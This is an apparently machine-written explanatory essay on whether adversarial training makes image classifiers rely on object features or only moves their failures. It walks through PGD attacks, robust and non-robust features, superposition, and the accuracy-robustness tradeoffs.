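# Does training against adversarial examples make classifiers understand objects better, or does it move their failures elsewhere?

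## Adversarial training, and what would count as understanding an object

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "airliner". Most classifiers of the past decade are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure tunes these parameters until the outputs match the labels that people gave to a large collection of photographs. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it, although the correct label has not changed. Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Its most obvious use is to defend classifiers against such inputs. Some researchers claim that it also pushes a classifier towards the properties that make an object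 what it is, while others think that it mostly trades one kind of error for another.

The standard example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted each of its pixel values up or down by .007, which is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the network GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the figure as reproduced in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks with excellent test scores had not learned "the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They compared such networks to a Potemkin village, because they are convincing on ordinary pictures but not on others.

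If that is right, an obvious remedy is to train classifiers on the adversarial examples that expose the weakness. It is less obvious whether this improves their understanding of objects or only their performance on such examples, just as a student who practises on hundreds of trick questions may learn the subject or only get better at trick questions.

### How an attack works

Training uses a loss, a number that increases as the classifier's output gets worse. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. An attack instead holds the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels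 to increase the loss.

The attacker works within a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the rules permit. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda example, uses the whole budget in one step. It shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that would work. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is slower and stronger. It takes several smaller steps, computes a new gradient at each, and after every step moves any pixel that has left the budget back within it, which is called projection.

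Three pixels are enough to follow it. Let their brightness be 100, 150 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 per pixel and a step size of 5. Suppose the gradient at the start is (0.4, −0.1, 0.2), so that brightening the first and third pixels raises the loss and brightening the second lowers it. The attack keeps only the signs and moves each pixel by 5, to 105, 145 and 205. At this new point the classifier responds a little differently, and suppose that all three signs are now positive. The next step leads to 110, 150 and 210. The first and third pixels have moved by 10 in total, 2 more than the budget permits, so the projection sets them to 108 and 208. After two steps the picture is 108, 150, 208. One line covers the whole procedure, with α for the step size:

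new pixel = clip(current pixel + α · sign(gradient), original pixel − ε, original pixel + ε)

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small shifts can change a label because their effects add up. If a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. With ε = 8 and m = 1/3, the sum rises by 8 for three values and by 8,192 for the 3,072 values in a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, even though no value moves by more than 8. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspect that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and the success of a one-step attack supports this.

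### Two ways to measure a change

In the three-pixel example, the changes are 8, 0 and 8. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, which is 8. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, √(64 + 0 + 64), or about 11.3. The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. Under an L∞ budget of 8, the attacker may change all three pixels by 8, which has an L2 size of about 13.9. Under an L2 budget of 8, changing one pixel by 8 would use the whole budget, and the projection would scale the example's changes down to about 5.7, 0 and 5.7.

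The contrast is sharper on real pictures. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for classifiers under attack, sets budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attack within the L∞ budget can change every value by about 3% of its range. Within the L2 budget, it could change a single value by half its range if it left all the others unchanged.

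### Training against the attack

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on pictures as they come. Nothing in that aim mentions an adversary, and so, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, observe, nobody should be surprised that the resulting models fall to one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed the aim itself:

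min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for a picture, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The change to the picture is δ, and S is the set of changes that the budget permits, for example all those in which no pixel moves by more than ε. E is the average over pictures and labels from the source of the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that gives the highest loss for this picture and these parameters. The outer part is the training, which looks for parameters that keep this highest loss small on average.

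In practice the two alternate. The procedure draws a batch of labelled pictures, runs PGD on each against the current parameters, and then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures under their original labels. Each update changes the classifier, so attacks computed against the old parameters are out of date and PGD has to run again for the next batch. With seven attack steps, one update needs eight gradient computations, where ordinary training needs one.

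Two parts of this method rest more on experiment than on theory. The first is the update, which treats the attacked picture as fixed and follows the ordinary gradient at that picture. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima, but neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely on the fact that the loss kept falling in their runs. The second is PGD, which may not find the worst permitted change. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single pictures, and the final losses lay close together, which suggests that other attacks using gradients will not do much better.

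Adversarial training can fail if the inner attack is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step method at large budgets, the networks fitted the narrow set of pictures it produces and had no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD worked better. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven steps of size 2, the robust model (one trained adversarially) reached a clean accuracy, or accuracy on unaltered pictures, of 87.3%. The wider of their two networks reached 95.2% as a standard model, without adversarial training.

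Robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack, depends on the attack used. The same robust model scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Croce and colleagues therefore treat every such figure as an upper bound. Finding the true value would require checking every permitted change, which is infeasible for networks of any useful size.

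### The assumption about labels

The training loop gives the label of x to every x + δ within the budget, and nobody checks whether the label still fits the altered picture. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the method replaces a human labeller with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". Copying the label is valid only if no permitted change turns the object into a different one. Several later arguments depend on whether this condition holds.

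A very large perturbation budget lets an attacker erase the object from the picture. Mądry and colleagues made this point against an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, since an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half of its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey.

It can also fail at budgets in common use. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, trying to turn each into a different digit within a fixed L∞ budget. They then asked people what they saw, and counted an alteration as successful when more than 70% of them agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.3, the budget Mądry and colleagues had used for their digit classifier, 21% of the alterations succeeded. At 0.4, 37% did, or 88% when people made the alterations by hand. A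 model that keeps its original answer on such a picture is counted as robust even though it is wrong, a fault Tramèr and colleagues call excessive invariance.

Photographs seem to leave more room between the usual perturbation budget and a change that alters the object. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. The usual L∞ budget for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is 4/255, which allows an L2 change of at most about 6 on a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. If the pixel scales are the same, both swaps are well outside the budget. But the two pictures are demonstrations, made without searching for the smallest swap, so a smaller one might still fit within the budget.

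A better measure of distance could settle the matter only in part. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always places pictures with the same label nearer to each other than to pictures with a different label is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could classify new pictures perfectly by giving each one the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

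A norm budget can include pictures that deserve a new label, and it also excludes many that should keep their old one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) treats norms as proxies for human perception and distinguishes changes that nobody can detect from changes that people may notice but that preserve the content. Its example of the second kind is a pirate stream of a pay-per-view boxing match. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, and viewers notice but do not care. A copyright filter should still recognise the match.

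### What could stand in for understanding

Nobody can directly measure whether a network understands what a cow is. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. They advise against crediting a classifier with a high-level ability when a shortcut, a rule that does well on the usual test but fails elsewhere, would explain its score. Researchers can only observe behaviour, and several kinds of behaviour can serve as stand-ins for understanding.

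Suppose a classifier labels nearly all ordinary photographs of cows correctly. Most of those cows stand on grass, so a grass detector would do almost as well. Geirhos and colleagues built a small version of this problem with stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the shape. Clean accuracy shows that a classifier has learned some rule that works on pictures like the training pictures, but not which rule it has learned.

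A test under distribution shift, where the pictures differ from the training pictures in some systematic way, can eliminate some of the candidates. A cow on a beach defeats the grass detector. It does nothing against a shortcut that happens to survive on beaches, and scores on shifted pictures are awkward to compare, because models with better clean accuracy tend to do better on these too. (Effective robustness, accuracy on shifted data beyond what clean accuracy would predict, is a correction for this.)

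A good score here also doesn't imply resistance to attack. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) took a vision transformer, a current type of image network, already trained on 14 million pictures, and trained it further on smaller collections. On one of these, Caltech-256, several versions reached about 90% clean accuracy but only about 10% under a 15-step PGD attack with an L∞ budget of only 1/255. In a separate test on unfamiliar styles of picture, accuracy followed clean accuracy. People who judge understanding by shifted accuracy could therefore reach the opposite verdict on the same family of models from people who judge it by robust accuracy.

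Researchers can also test the effect of background alone, by changing the scenery or removing the animal. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that described a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. People also use context, but their accuracy drops much less without it. Failure on this test is more informative than success, because a classifier that ignores the grass may still rely on the texture of the animal's hide.

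One test uses pictures in which two cues disagree, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. Standard networks tend to answer "elephant". Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue. A high value shows that a network favors shape when the cues conflict, but not that its decision depends on how the parts of a cat fit together. Texture is also a real attribute of an animal, and Geirhos and colleagues object only to a classifier that treats it as the whole definition.

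Unforeseen attacks test whether a robust model has gained anything beyond resistance to the attack it was trained on. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) defines them as attacks that the designer of the defence did not know about and that leave the true label unchanged. Its suite includes snow, warping, distortions from JPEG compression, and fog whose pattern an optimiser adjusts until the classifier errs. Random versions of such distortions did little harm. Success against the suite would be evidence of something more general, though the paper notes that it does not cover every conceivable attack. Results also depend on the strength of the distortion. One model with L2 training seemed well defended against slight warping but failed when the warping was stronger.

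The remaining proxy for understanding is whether a classifier makes the same mistakes as people. If it fails on the same pictures and gives the same wrong answers, it may well be using similar cues, whereas a classifier that only matches people's overall score could be using quite different ones. Standard networks label as "guitar" many pictures that look to people like abstract patterns, noise or even food. Still, human error is an odd standard for knowledge. Gilmer and colleagues note that camouflage deceives people, and that adversarial pictures can too when time is short. A classifier that made the same mistakes would be more like a person without understanding cows any better. In medicine, as Geirhos and colleagues remark, the aim may be to do better than people.

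Researchers weigh these observations differently and hold three views of adversarial training. The first is that attacks exploit cues that predict the label but that people do not use, and that training against attacks removes those cues and leaves features that belong more to the object. The second is that the training closes the gap its own attacks exploit but leaves other gaps open or creates new ones. Wei Dai, commenting on the LessWrong post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* by Zack M. Davis (2024), called adversarial training "merely patching symptoms". The third is that the effect of adversarial examples on what a classifier learns, and so their benefit, depends on how researchers use them.

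## The first view: attacks remove cues that people do not use

Standard training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that helps predict the label, even one too faint for people to notice. On the first view, attacks work by reversing these faint patterns, and adversarial training removes the reward for using them. Most of the case for this view comes from two papers by overlapping groups at MIT. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made the argument with a small mathematical model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested it on photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

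### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry the animal looks. They scale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if its score tends to have the same sign as the label y:

E [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

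It is a robust feature if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst change that the budget permits:

E [ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered pictures, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. Suppose the furriness score averages 0.6 in the direction of the correct class and the attacker can lower that by 0.2. The score still averages 0.4, so furriness is a robust feature. If the score for some faint texture averages 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, it falls to −0.2, so the texture is a non-robust feature.

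The loss in standard training depends only on how useful a feature is, so the classifier uses both scores. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. Under adversarial training, the attack makes the texture score count against the correct label. This raises the loss, so the classifier does better without that score.

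Neither definition requires a cue to belong to the object. The grass behind a cow covers thousands of pixels, and changing each of them slightly does not hide it, so a score for grass could well be both useful and robust. The definitions can explain why adversarial training removes fragile cues, but showing that the remaining cues belong to the object takes separate evidence.

### Why dropping fragile cues costs accuracy

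In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, each input has one strong feature and d weak ones, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. For example, if d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d, then η = 0.03.

A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, because independent errors mostly cancel. The mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. To maximize clean accuracy, a classifier should rely on the weak features and give little weight to the strong one.

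An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The accuracy of the average then drops from about 99.9% to about 0.1%. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 does not change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this conflict in this model. A classifier with an error rate of e on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19e, so a clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 19% under attack. The factor 19 is 0.95/0.05. The strong feature points to the wrong class on 5% of unaltered inputs, and a classifier with a total error rate of 1% must label at least four fifths of these correctly. After the attack, inputs whose strong feature is right have exactly the same distribution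 as these misleading inputs from the other class. The classifier therefore wrongly gives at least four fifths of these attacked inputs the other class's label. It labels at most one fifth of the 95% correctly, which is 19% of all inputs. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself.

In the model, a robust classifier ignores exactly the cues that an attacker can reverse, which supports the first view. But these weak features are real evidence about the label, and together they predict it better than the strong feature does. Without them, the error rate on unaltered inputs rises from about 0.1% to 5%.

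Real networks also lose clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8%. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were very few training pictures, particularly of handwritten digits, but this advantage disappeared as they added more.

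How much accuracy adversarial training sacrifices depends on the data, though. In the model, the loss follows from the assumption that the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues describe another distribution in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training on that distribution finds an accurate but fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds the perfectly accurate and robust one.

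### Taking the fragile cues out of the pictures

If classifiers are vulnerable because their training pictures contain non-robust features, standard training on pictures without those features should produce a more robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They could not delete features from a photograph directly, so they used a robust model, trained with an L2 budget of 0.5, to select which features to keep.

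For each training picture, such as one of a dog, the procedure picks another at random, perhaps of a ship, and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent until the robust model's last internal layer gives nearly the same numbers for it as for the dog. The adjusted picture goes into a new training set with the label "dog". Because the starting picture was chosen at random, whatever is left of the ship has no systematic connection with the label. Ideally, only the features that the robust model uses still predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these pictures in the standard way, without attacks, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

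| Training method and pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, pictures built with a robust model | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, pictures built with a standard model | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The last row is the control, which used a standard model in the same procedure. It gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness, so the improvement came from the choice of features and not from rebuilding the images. Networks with a different design from the original model showed the same pattern, so the images probably did not just encode the original model's parameters.

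Still, 21.85% is far below 70.90%. The gap arises partly because the new network does worse on pictures it has not seen, and partly because ordinary photographs differ from the rebuilt ones. At ε = 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77% on its training pictures, 62% on new rebuilt pictures and 48% on ordinary photographs.

Later tests of this experiment gave less favorable results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt CIFAR-10 in much the same way and used AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. In one comparison, robust accuracy was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

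The change from an L2 to an L∞ budget might explain some of this, but Li and colleagues also rebuilt pictures with models trained against L∞ attacks, and the results were still poor. They conclude that the data cannot be the only source of the weakness. Crawford and colleagues blame non-robust features that survive the rebuilding, which would mean that the original explanation could still be correct and that the procedure removes those features poorly. Either way, the experiment shows that changing only the training pictures can produce some robustness to small L2 attacks, but not that it can replace adversarial training.

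### Training on labels that look wrong

In their other, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a target class, and altered the picture within an L2 budget of 0.5 until a standard model gave it the target label. Then they stored the altered picture under that label. A picture of a dog with an invisible alteration might be stored as a cat, so the whole set looks mislabelled to a person.

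A network trained from scratch on this set, with target classes chosen at random, correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figure was 87.9%. A person would say that every training picture was mislabelled, except those whose random target happened to match, so the network must have learned something about cats from alterations that made a classifier label dogs as cats.

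An attack that pushes a picture towards "cat" may add a faint trace of a robust cat feature, which the network could then learn from. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. A stricter version of the experiment avoids this problem by shifting every label to the next class in a fixed order. Visible features are then consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from them would mislabel ordinary photographs. The network trained on this set still classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and only 16.2% of its answers followed the shifted labels.

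When Ilyas and colleagues built the shifted set by attacking a robust model, the result reversed. Only 5.8% of the new network's answers were correct, and 65.5% followed the shift. The network had learned from the visible animals because the alterations gave it little to learn from. This is the best evidence in the paper that adversarial training changes which cues a classifier uses, since attacks with the same budget and procedure transferred a useful hidden signal from the standard model but hardly any from the robust one.

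The experiment may also explain transfer, in which an alteration made to fool one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar photographs would tend to learn the same fragile cues. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted set, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set.

### Adversarial examples that carry no information

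Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack need not use informative cues. He trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 in addition to the target network, and changed the attack so that it fooled the target while the ten others still classified the image correctly. With an L2 budget, the new attack fooled its target 99.3% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD. But on a freshly trained network, only 1.7% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 82.5% for ordinary PGD.

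He then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A network trained on his altered pictures classified 2.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 70.8% of its answers matched the shifted labels. The alterations had exploited faults specific to one network and contained nothing about the target class that another network could learn.

Nakkiran also built a toy problem in which such faults appear without any fragile cue in the data. The task is to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with a little noise in each pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels failed on nearly every test picture after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data and became fragile only as it fitted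 the wrong labels.

In a response published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their thesis was that fixing bugs would not be enough, because useful fragile features also exist. They also welcomed the finding that his examples did not transfer, since their account predicts that only alterations that use shared features should transfer. This seems a fair answer to the existence of bugs, but it gives up the stronger reading of their title and leaves open how much of an ordinary attack exploits bugs.

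Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. He notes that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the real data. For example, a function can match furriness on every real photograph but give very different values for slightly altered ones. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features, so their presence tells us nothing about a particular dataset. In response to a related construction by Goh, Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formal definition does not quite capture what they mean. They rely instead on their experiments, in which a network trained on altered pictures did well on ordinary photographs. It would not have done so if the features involved had been artificial constructions of this kind.

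Crawford and colleagues re-examine how common bugs are. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measure how much an alteration changes the copies' average output. If the output hardly changes, they count the alteration as a bug of the attacked network. If it changes about as much as it differs between real pictures of the two classes, the alteration has changed features that all the copies use. On standard models, they find many bugs among the successful alterations made by very weak attacks, while stronger attacks mostly change shared features. So ordinary PGD finds bugs at small budgets, although Nakkiran needed a special attack to get them at larger ones.

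After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. But examples made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label about 86% of the time.

Robust models also resisted bugs at small budgets, and on CIFAR-10 an attacker needed a budget of around 32/255 to change their shared features enough for the attack to work. This complicates the first view, because adversarial training appears to remove accidental blind spots as well as fragile cues. A classifier can lose a blind spot without learning anything more about dogs, so a rise in robust accuracy is a poor measure of how much the classifier's features have improved.

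### A dispute about storage

Since 2025, several papers have tried to explain adversarial examples by how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap, an arrangement researchers call superposition. Three features can share a two-dimensional layer as arrows 120 degrees apart, but each arrow has a component of −0.5 along each of the others, so turning one feature up lowers the readings of the other two. An attacker who nudges many overlapping features at once might add up enough of this interference to change the label.

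Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found about twice as much interference, on average, in standard models as in robust ones. Adversarial inputs activated many interfering features in a standard model and few in a robust one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports an experiment in a toy network. When the network had room for every feature, all 1,000 attacks failed at every attack budget tested, because the only way to move an input from one class to another was to give it more of the other class's features. Robust accuracy fell as more features were packed into the same space.

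On this account, a network's features could be sensible and still leave it open to attack. Adversarial training would then help by reducing the overlap between stored features rather than by teaching the network better cues. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tries to reconcile the two explanations. It argues that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap between them. In its experiments, the abandoned features had caused more interference on average than the ones the network kept. On an artificial dataset with a known list of non-robust features, the network dropped exactly those.

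If the argument holds for photographs, the change that Ilyas and colleagues described also reduces superposition, and the two accounts are compatible. But photographs come with no such list, and the toy network shows only that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples. In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares, they had a different cause.

### Did the lost cues belong to the object?

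The mislabelled-picture experiment shows that fragile cues help classify new photographs, but not what those cues are. They could be accidental patterns in the dataset, or parts of the animal too small for people to notice when an attacker changes them.

Li and colleagues argue that these cues are not real features in any interesting sense. Besides ordinary training with labels, they used three methods that learn from unlabeled pictures: matching two altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. After each, they trained a simple classifier on top of what the network had learned. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary pictures, and measured a feature set's usefulness by the lowest of the four results.

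On CIFAR-10, pictures built to contain robust features scored 0.791, compared with 0.307 for pictures built to contain non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues compare the non-robust features to a backdoor trigger, a pattern planted in training data so that its presence alone determines a model's output. Such a pattern predicts the label very well but has nothing to do with the object. In further tests, adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

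This result counts against the word "features" in the title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper, but it supports the first view as a whole. If the fragile cues are tricks for predicting labels, a classifier that loses them has lost little knowledge of objects. The non-robust pictures came from a model trained with labels, which could have favoured that method, but Li and colleagues also tried non-robust features from the three other methods, and those did not carry over either. Requiring cues to carry over between training methods is still a choice. A cue that only one method picks up can be a true attribute of the animal, and the fragile cues did work on photographs that the network had never seen.

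Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose almost the opposite. They think many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. To test this, they trained a network on attacked pictures with random labels, so that it should learn only non-robust features. They then tested it on pictures rebuilt with a robust model, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should have done no better than chance.

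It scored between 24% and 31% on the nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, and between 21% and 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. With the shifted labels, which guard against leaks, a second network scored between 22% and 24% on the ImageNet pictures but only between 11% and 14% on CIFAR-10.

The inference assumes that the rebuilt pictures contain no separate non-robust features, so Crawford and colleagues' finding that such pictures still contain some makes it less secure. But if Springer and colleagues are even partly right, adversarial training discards some real details, such as a cat's whiskers, along with the noise. A classifier could then become harder to fool while retaining less information about those details. Defenders of the first view would have to argue that relying on larger details is worth losing some smaller real ones, which is a weaker claim than that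 the training removes only cues that people do not use.

### What raises a robust model's score

Many people find the visual evidence persuasive. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change would most affect the classifier's answer. The plots looked like noise for standard models but followed the edges of the object for robust models, even though the researchers had only scaled the values and clipped extremes.

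Next they ran attacks with budgets far larger than in training, for example an L2 budget of 40 instead of 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. Attacks on a standard model produced noisy-looking copies of the original pictures, while attacks on a robust model often produced pictures that looked like members of another class. Gradually blending one of these with its original gave a plausible series of pictures in between.

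Ilyas and colleagues explain the clearer gradients with a model of two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions around opposite means. A standard classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose that the means are ±1 along one direction, with variance 1, and ±0.1 along another, with variance 0.01. The weights are 1 and 10, so the gradient points mostly along the second direction, although the classes differ ten times as much along the first. In the formula that Ilyas and colleagues derive for adversarial training with a small L2 budget, the means stay the same and each variance v becomes

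v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights about 0.84 and 0.73. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the two means shrinks from 79 to 35 degrees. A step along the gradient now takes an input much more directly towards the other class, which is what the altered photographs seem to show.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this property in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They repeatedly adjusted an input's pixels to raise the robust model's score for a chosen class. With one classifier per dataset, the method could generate new pictures, fill in missing regions, turn one kind of object into another and sharpen low-resolution images, even though the classifier had not been trained to produce pictures. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier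 Guidance* (2022) applies the idea to diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many steps, and uses a robust classifier's gradients to steer them towards a class. According to the paper, the same procedure with a standard classifier tends to produce imperceptible and meaningless changes.

These pictures are better evidence for the first view than robust accuracy is. Removing blind spots could raise robust accuracy without improving any feature, but it would not by itself explain why raising the score for "dog" produces something that looks like a dog. However, the researchers mostly judged the likeness by eye, and experiments with human observers test it more strictly. A convincing snout also does not show whether the classifier needs the snout to be in the right place on the head. Testing that requires direct measurements of shape.

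## The second view: training closes one gap and leaves or opens others

A robust model can produce a convincing image of a snout and still make errors that the attack used in training never exposed. On the second view, this is expected because adversarial training corrects the failures its own attack finds but creates no general pressure to use better features.

Wei Dai, who charged that the training patches symptoms, wrote that classifiers by default put too much weight on fine, pixel-level detail and answer confidently even when this detail contradicts the overall shape. Adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on certain features, but in his view it leaves the underlying problem in place. He offered this as an impression from a video on adversarial robustness, without measurements. It can be tested, because if the underlying problem remains, robust models should go wrong in places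 that the training attack doesn't reach.

In the same comment he noted that adversarial training needs a description of what the attacker may do and correct labels for the altered inputs. The description may omit an attack, and a label copied from the original picture may not fit the altered one. Even when the description and labels are correct, training can go wrong, because the easiest way for the classifier to resist an attack may be to rely more on the background.

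### Why an attack can make scenery more useful

A robust feature doesn't, by definition, have to belong to the object, so adversarial training could favour grass over hooves. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that it often does something like this. They distinguish core features, which belong to the object, from spurious features, which only tend to occur with it.

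Their mathematical model predicts a number instead of a class. The correct number is a weighted sum of the core features plus noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no information once the core ones are known. A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results. Without an attack, the best predictor gives the spurious features no weight.

Now suppose that an attacker may change the features within a budget ε. The damage depends on the weights, written θ, and on the norm that limits the attack:

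- Under an L∞ budget, every feature can move by ε, so the prediction can shift by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.
- Under an L2 budget, the attacker does best by moving each feature in proportion to its weight, which shifts the prediction by ε times the L2 norm of the weights.
- Under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, the attacker should spend everything on the feature with the largest weight. The prediction shifts by ε times that weight.

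For weights of 3 and 4 and a budget of 1, the largest shifts are 7 under an L∞ attack, 5 under L2 and 4 under L1. Each is the budget times the weights' size in the dual of the attack's norm, written ‖θ‖q. An attack norm p and its dual q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L∞ and L1 are each other's duals and L2 is its own.

The attacker always pushes the prediction further from the correct number, so an error of size e becomes e + ε‖θ‖q. If the errors without an attack follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average squared error under attack is

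c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖q)²

Here c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. When ε = 0, the expression reduces to σ², the ordinary squared error. As ε grows, keeping the dual norm small becomes more important than keeping σ small.

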